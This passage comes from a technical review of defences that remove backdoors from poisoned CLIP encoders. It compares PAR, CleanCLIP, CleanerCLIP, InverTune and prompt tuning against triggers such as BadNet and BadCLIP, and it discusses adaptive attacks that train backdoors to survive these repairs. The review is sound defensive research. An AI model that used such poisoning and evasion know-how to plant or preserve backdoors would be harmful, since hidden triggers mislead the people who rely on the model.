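| Trigger | ResNet-50, zero-shot | ResNet-50, COCO | ViT-B/32, zero-shot | ViT-B/32, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 14.5% / 6.3% | 19.4% / 6.5% | 6.4% / 0.1% | 11.2% / 1.4% |
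| Striped patch | 62.3% / 42.4% | 52.1% / 20.9% | 86.8% / 50.1% | 84.7% / 51.6% |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 19.5% / 0.0% | 44.3% / 1.6% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 2.9% / 1.5% |
| Striped overlay | 61.8% / 0.1% | 76.0% / 5.0% | 15.2% / 0.1% | 22.4% / 1.7% |
| Triangles | 48.7% / 10.3% | 71.6% / 24.1% | 91.4% / 15.9% | 98.5% / 91.5% |
| Text | 42.4% / 18.1% | 32.5% / 11.4% | 62.9% / 37.3% | 55.4% / 45.4% |
| BadCLIP | 40.1% / 30.4% | 62.6% / 31.2% | 19.6% / 18.2% | 28.5% / 27.1% |

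PAR removed more of the backdoor in every case, with about the same clean accuracy. It lowered zero-shot accuracy from 57–59% to 53–54% for the ResNet-50 and from 59–60% to 54–56% for the vision transformer.

The structured triggers were harder to remove than noise, with one exception. CleanCLIP cut the striped overlay to 15.2% in the vision transformer but only to 61.8% in the ResNet-50. It left the triangles at 91.4% in the vision transformer. A defender can't infer from one encoder which triggers will survive in another.

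The triangles also show that a single test can be misleading. In the vision transformer, PAR cut the triangles' zero-shot success rate to 15.9%, but they still worked on 91.5% of photos in retrieval. The appendix by Singh and colleagues confirms that the model was badly compromised, since it ranked a correct caption first for 43.4% of ordinary photos but only 2.1% of triggered ones. Raising the threshold to 2.3 barely helped.

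Much of the progress against BadCLIP comes from better CleanCLIP settings rather than from PAR. Singh and colleagues tested both methods on the poisoned ResNet-50 that Liang and colleagues had published with the attack. In earlier tests, the backdoor still worked on about 90% of images after CleanCLIP. With a higher learning rate and larger batches, CleanCLIP reduced this to 40.1%, at nearly the same accuracy. With PAR, the backdoor worked on 30.4%. BadCLIP is therefore less persistent than it seemed from the earlier figures, though neither method removes it.

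### How much of the gain comes from PAR's loss?

PAR also used a different training schedule. It made 10 passes over the clean data, twice as many as CleanCLIP, and started at a higher learning rate. Singh and colleagues separated the two effects by running PAR's loss with CleanCLIP's schedule:

| Trigger on ResNet-50 | CleanCLIP | PAR's loss, CleanCLIP's schedule | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 51.5% | 42.4% |
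| Striped overlay | 61.8% | 25.4% | 0.1% |

The new loss clearly helped against the overlay. For the patch, the loss and the schedule seem to have contributed about equally, but PAR's result had a standard deviation of 6 points across runs, so the exact split is unreliable.

PAR also alters some training images. It adds random noise to half of them and blanks out a rectangle covering 0.5% to 1% of the image in half of them. Against the striped overlay, blanking alone left a success rate of 18.7%, noise alone left 0.2%, and both together left 0.1%. Singh and colleagues report no run that omits both, so it isn't clear how well the loss works by itself.

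The noise might explain which structured triggers PAR removes, because strong random noise hides a faint pattern more easily than a bold one. In the ResNet-50, the attack success rate remaining after PAR rises with the pattern's opacity, from 0.1% for stripes at 3% opacity to 10.3% for triangles at 15%, 18.1% for text at 50%, and 42.4% for the fully opaque patch. If noise is the reason, PAR is still biased towards some triggers, although towards fewer than CleanCLIP is.

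### What PAR costs

A user rarely knows whether a downloaded encoder has a backdoor, so the damage a repair method does to a clean model matters too. PAR lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned ResNet-50 from 59.6% to 54.3%. Fine-tuning on CC3M probably accounts for most of this drop, since Liang and colleagues lost more than four points with the plain CLIP loss on a clean copy.

Using less data made both results worse. With 50,000 pairs instead of 250,000, the striped patch still worked on 76.8% of images, and accuracy fell to 48.4%. Poisoned pairs left in the data also made the repair less effective. When Singh and colleagues put 50 of them into the 250,000, the striped overlay's success rate after PAR rose from 0.1% to 10.7%, and accuracy fell by nearly three points.

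Computer-generated images could spare the defender from having to collect clean data. For the striped patch in the vision transformer, Singh and colleagues compared CC3M with SynthCLIP, a set of captions with images from a text-to-image model:

| Cleaning data | ASR | ImageNet accuracy | COCO retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 pairs from CC3M | 50.1% | 54.4% | 69.5% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
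| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7% | 48.0% | 69.4% |

Cleaning with synthetic data removed far more of the backdoor. It also lowered ImageNet accuracy by up to 12 points from the original 59.8%, but barely affected retrieval.

PAR did best on the largest encoder, a ViT-L/14. The striped patch no longer worked at all after PAR, but it still worked on 84.5% of images after CleanCLIP. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.8% with PAR and to 68.7% with CleanCLIP. PAR did less well on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The striped patch still worked on 60.1% of COCO photos after PAR, about the same as after CleanCLIP, and clean retrieval accuracy fell from 85.0% to 74.4%.

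Nearly all these models were poisoned during fine-tuning, and poisoning a model while training it from scratch can embed a backdoor more deeply. Singh and colleagues tried PAR on one model poisoned from scratch with the Blended trigger, and the attack's success rate fell from 91.3% to 0%. This result is encouraging but limited, because the model had trained on only a million image-text pairs and its zero-shot accuracy was about 6%.

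### Altering the captions

*CleanerCLIP* adds altered captions to CleanCLIP's training. In each pass, it picks 1,000 captions and makes two new versions of each. One keeps only the main subject, verb and object, so "a brown dog chases a small red ball" might become "dog chases ball". The other replaces the nouns, the verb or the adjectives with random words, as in "lamp chases ball". An extra loss term trains the model to match the image with the first version and not the second.

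On OpenAI's ResNet-50, *CleanerCLIP* reports these attack success rates:

| Attack | Before repair | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | CleanerCLIP, target in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 91.28% | 1.88% | 0.45% | 6.77% |
| Blended | 68.7% | 13.29% | 12.84% | 46.72% |
| BadCLIP | 99.27% | 69.87% | 17.85% | 28.08% |

The altered captions made a large difference to BadCLIP and almost none to Blended. For BadCLIP, the method used 3,000 captions per pass instead of 1,000. A defender doesn't know which attack they face, but could use 3,000 every time with little loss of accuracy, which was 51.29% with 3,000 altered captions and 51.53% with 50. Fine-tuning caused a larger drop, from 58.77%.

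According to the paper, the random words break the link between the trigger and the target's meaning. But this training uses clean images, so the encoder never sees the trigger during it. The extra loss may mainly move the text embeddings, so that those of sentences about bananas are no longer close to those of triggered images. In that case, the trigger could still strongly change the image encoder's output, and a classifier that doesn't use the text encoder might still be vulnerable.

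### Guessing the trigger first

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune* (2026), try to reconstruct the backdoor before repairing it. Their method has three steps.

The first step looks for the target class. The defender searches for a single faint pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without choosing a class in advance. In a backdoored model, the easiest mistake to cause is often the one the attacker has planted. The guess is therefore the class whose share of predictions rises most when the defender adds the pattern:

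$$y_t=\arg\max_y\left(P_{\text{pattern}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\right)$$

With BadCLIP and "mushroom" as the target, the share of images classified as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. In other cases, the target gained only slightly more than another class. With WaNet, for example, "mushroom" gained 26.38 points and "agaric", a type of mushroom, gained 25.99.

In the second step, the defender reconstructs a trigger for that class by optimising a pattern and a mask that determines where the pattern covers the image. The optimisation aims to make triggered images match the target text while keeping the mask small and the images similar to the originals. The reconstructed trigger needn't look like the real one. Across six attacks, the reconstructed triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images.

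The third step changes only the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. InverTune compares average activations with and without the trigger, picks the layers where they differ most, and selects the most affected neurons in those layers. In a ResNet-50, these neurons are all in the last of its four stages. InverTune then fine-tunes them for 200 steps to respond the same way to an image and its triggered copy. A second loss term keeps similarities between clean images and texts close to their original values. Without that term, accuracy fell to 0.12%.

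InverTune reduced BadNet's success rate to 0.02% and BadCLIP's to 0.49%, but lowered accuracy by two to three points. It took about two hours on one consumer graphics card. On a clean model, InverTune lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points, compared with more than five for PAR, so it does much less harm when used as a precaution.

Sun and colleagues also present a theorem that the pattern from the first step is functionally equivalent to the trigger. The proof assumes that the backdoor is the easiest way to fool the model, which is most of what has to be proved. In their experiments, the two weren't interchangeable. When they used the first pattern for the repair instead of a reconstructed trigger, BadCLIP still worked on 54.33% of images.

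A wrong guess at the target can make the repair useless. In the BadCLIP model with "mushroom" as the target, Sun and colleagues deliberately gave the later steps other classes:

| Class used for the repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 0.49% |
| Agaric | 0.97% |
| Maillot | 49.38% |
| Cardigan | 57.56% |
| Bee | 78.88% |

The method searches ImageNet's 1,000 classes for the backdoor's target, and works only if it finds the target or a closely related class. Sun and colleagues argue that a target outside the list will usually have a closely related class on it. That seems reasonable for common objects, but less so for a person's name or a whole sentence, such as the repeated birthday cake caption in CC3M.

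In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) look for the target by comparing the objects CLIP recognises in an image with those found by a segmentation model, which divides an image into its parts. If CLIP detects an umbrella and the segmentation model does not, the image may contain a trigger. The method detected 87% to 90% of triggers in its tests, and the defender can then choose fine-tuning data for the affected classes. Unlike InverTune, the method needs images that contain the real trigger.

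### Changing the prompts instead of the encoder

Class-wise prompt tuning, a method from Kong and colleagues, changes the class descriptions and leaves both encoders as they are. It replaces the fixed words around each class name, such as "a photo of a", with four learned vectors per class. The text encoder then produces new class embeddings, which change the boundaries between classes.

To learn the vectors, the method simulates triggers on clean, labelled photos. For each photo, it takes the wrong class that the model scores highest and adds faint noise that moves the photo's embedding towards that of an image from that class. It then trains the vectors so that the model still classifies the altered photo correctly. For most photos, the chosen class won't be the attacker's target, so the method probably makes the class boundaries more robust in general instead of finding the backdoor.

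It needs a gap between triggered images and real images of the target. BadCLIP was meant to close that gap, but Kong and colleagues found that its triggered images still lie noticeably apart from real ones, and Sun and colleagues saw the same in their BadCLIP models. This weakens the idea that BadCLIP survives fine-tuning because its triggered images blend in with real ones, and it helps explain how new class boundaries can exclude triggered images.

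With 16 photos per class, prompt tuning cut BadNet's success rate from 96.51% to 0.08% and BadCLIP's from 98.81% to 0.54%. To simulate a trigger, the method normally moves a photo towards the most distant image of the assumed target class. When Kong and colleagues used the closest image instead, BadCLIP's success rate was 24.71%.

Average accuracy over seven attacks stayed at 58.9%. The repair may still have reduced accuracy, because learned prompts often raise accuracy on the dataset they are learned from, which can offset a loss. Accuracy on the BadNet model rose to 60.56% with one learned vector per class instead of four, and fell to 55.77% with sixteen.

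In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) add learned vectors to the layers of the image encoder. One loss term pushes the features in deeper layers away from their original values, while another keeps the classification correct. They aim to make the encoder keep only features that help with the user's task. The method trains 0.27% as many parameters as CLIP has and needs only a few labelled images per class. On ImageNet, it reduced the success rate of the most advanced multimodal attacks from 89.70% to 2.76%.

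### Comparing the methods

Only the last four rows below can be compared with each other, because they come from one set of experiments by Sun and colleagues, while the first three come from different set-ups. The last four all use a ResNet-50 poisoned by fine-tuning, and their accuracy column gives the points lost for BadNet, then BadCLIP.

| Method | Tested by | Clean data | Weights changed | Accuracy lost | BadNet ASR | BadCLIP ASR |
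|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Singh and colleagues | 250,000 pairs | Both encoders | 4.2, 5.2 | 6.3% | 30.4% |
| CleanerCLIP | *CleanerCLIP* | 500,000 pairs | Both encoders | 6.7, 7.5 | 0.45% | 17.85% |
| Class-wise prompt tuning | Kong and colleagues | 16,000 labelled photos | None, only prompts | None | 0.08% | 0.54% |
| CleanCLIP | Sun and colleagues | 500,000 pairs | Both encoders | 6.3, 4.1 | 4.62% | 75.17% |
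| PAR | Sun and colleagues | 500,000 pairs | Both encoders | 4.6, 7.4 | 6.03% | 17.78% |
| CleanerCLIP | Sun and colleagues | 500,000 pairs | Both encoders | 6.3, 6.6 | 3.87% | 21.16% |
| InverTune | Sun and colleagues | 50,000 photos | Some neurons in the image encoder | 2.1, 3.1 | 0.02% | 0.49% |

In the shared set-up, PAR and CleanerCLIP were not much better than CleanCLIP against the BadNet patch, but they were far better against BadCLIP, where CleanCLIP failed.

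InverTune has a small advantage in the accuracy comparison because it used photos from ImageNet, the dataset on which Sun and colleagues measured accuracy, while the other methods used CC3M. This can't fully explain its higher accuracy, because it also kept more retrieval accuracy on COCO after repair of the BadCLIP model: 69.58%, compared with 65.73% for PAR and 65.21% for CleanerCLIP.

PAR's results depended heavily on the encoder. Sun and colleagues found that after PAR, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 1.17% of the time on a ResNet-101 and 76.37% of the time on a ViT-B/32. Singh and colleagues had reported 18.2% for the ViT-B/32. Each group made its own BadCLIP triggers, and Sun and colleagues started PAR at a tenth of the original learning rate because, they said, the original settings didn't reproduce the published performance on their larger dataset. PAR relies on large early changes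 to the model, so the lower rate may have weakened it. Sun and colleagues were also comparing PAR with their own method, InverTune, which they didn't test against the striped, triangle or text triggers.

### Attackers who know about the repair

Because a defence that works on existing attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it, Singh and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on PAR. They used PAR to repair a model backdoored with the striped overlay, poisoned the model again with the same trigger, and ran PAR a second time. The second run might have returned the model to its original poisoned state, which now counted as far from the starting point. It didn't, and attack success fell from 98.0% to 0.1%. Accuracy dropped from 58.6% to 48.2% after the two repairs.

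This was a mild test because the attacker used a trigger that PAR already removed almost completely and didn't train the backdoor to withstand PAR. An attacker could simulate PAR while planting the backdoor, as Jin and colleagues simulated the victim's fine-tuning. The attacker could also use the striped patch, which still works on 42% to 50% of images after PAR.

Sun and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of InverTune. In one test, the attacker trained the backdoor so that its trigger would be hard to reconstruct, and the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.51% of images. The repair still reduced the real trigger's success rate to 0.01%. This is a more serious test than the one for PAR, but the attacker only targeted the second step, trigger reconstruction. Hiding the target class would be a more natural strategy, since a wrong guess of the class leaves most of the backdoor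 in place.

In an experiment on a model with four backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class, one round of InverTune left three of them working on more than 20% of images. A second round brought all four below 2.5%. A defender who doesn't know how many backdoors there are might stop after the first round.

The main experiments for CleanerCLIP and class-wise prompt tuning include no attacker who adapts to the defence. A later attack, BadCLIP++, gives some idea of how CleanerCLIP might fare against one. Liang and colleagues reported in 2026 that after CleanerCLIP was applied, BadCLIP still worked on 1.61% of images and BadCLIP++ on 96.32%. Their figure for BadCLIP is oddly low, given that the CleanerCLIP paper found 17.85% and Sun and colleagues found 21.16%. If they ran an unusually strong version of CleanerCLIP, the survival of BadCLIP++ is more striking. As with CleanCLIP, though,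 an attacker may need to control the training and not just the data to reach such a high figure.

### If the user trains a new classifier

Class-wise prompt tuning gives no protection once a user discards the learned prompts. It leaves the image encoder unchanged, so a triggered image has the same embedding as before. With ordinary class sentences, the BadNet trigger would again work on 96.51% of images. Text searches and new classes without learned prompts are also unprotected.

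A linear probe doesn't use text prompts, so repairing them would not change its result. That could be harmless for an encoder lightly poisoned with BadNet, since the trigger rarely fools a probe on such an encoder. For BadCLIP, or for a BadNet model poisoned from scratch, most triggered images could still be classified as the target class. Visual prompts do change the image embeddings, so a probe trained with them in place might benefit, but removing them restores the poisoned encoder.

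The other three methods change the model's weights, so their repairs stay with the model. It is less clear whether they protect a linear probe. *CleanerCLIP* trained linear probes on nine datasets but reported only clean accuracy, which doesn't show whether the trigger still works. Singh and colleagues state that the backdoor has no effect without the text encoder, so they didn't test it in chatbots that use only CLIP's image encoder. Their claim is too strong as a general rule, because BadCLIP often fooled linear probes.

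InverTune has the best indirect evidence that a repair carries over to linear probing. It trains the image encoder itself to ignore the trigger, and a plot of image embeddings by Sun and colleagues shows the triggered images back among their original classes after the repair. A probe should then classify most of them correctly, but the experiments cover only zero-shot classification and retrieval.
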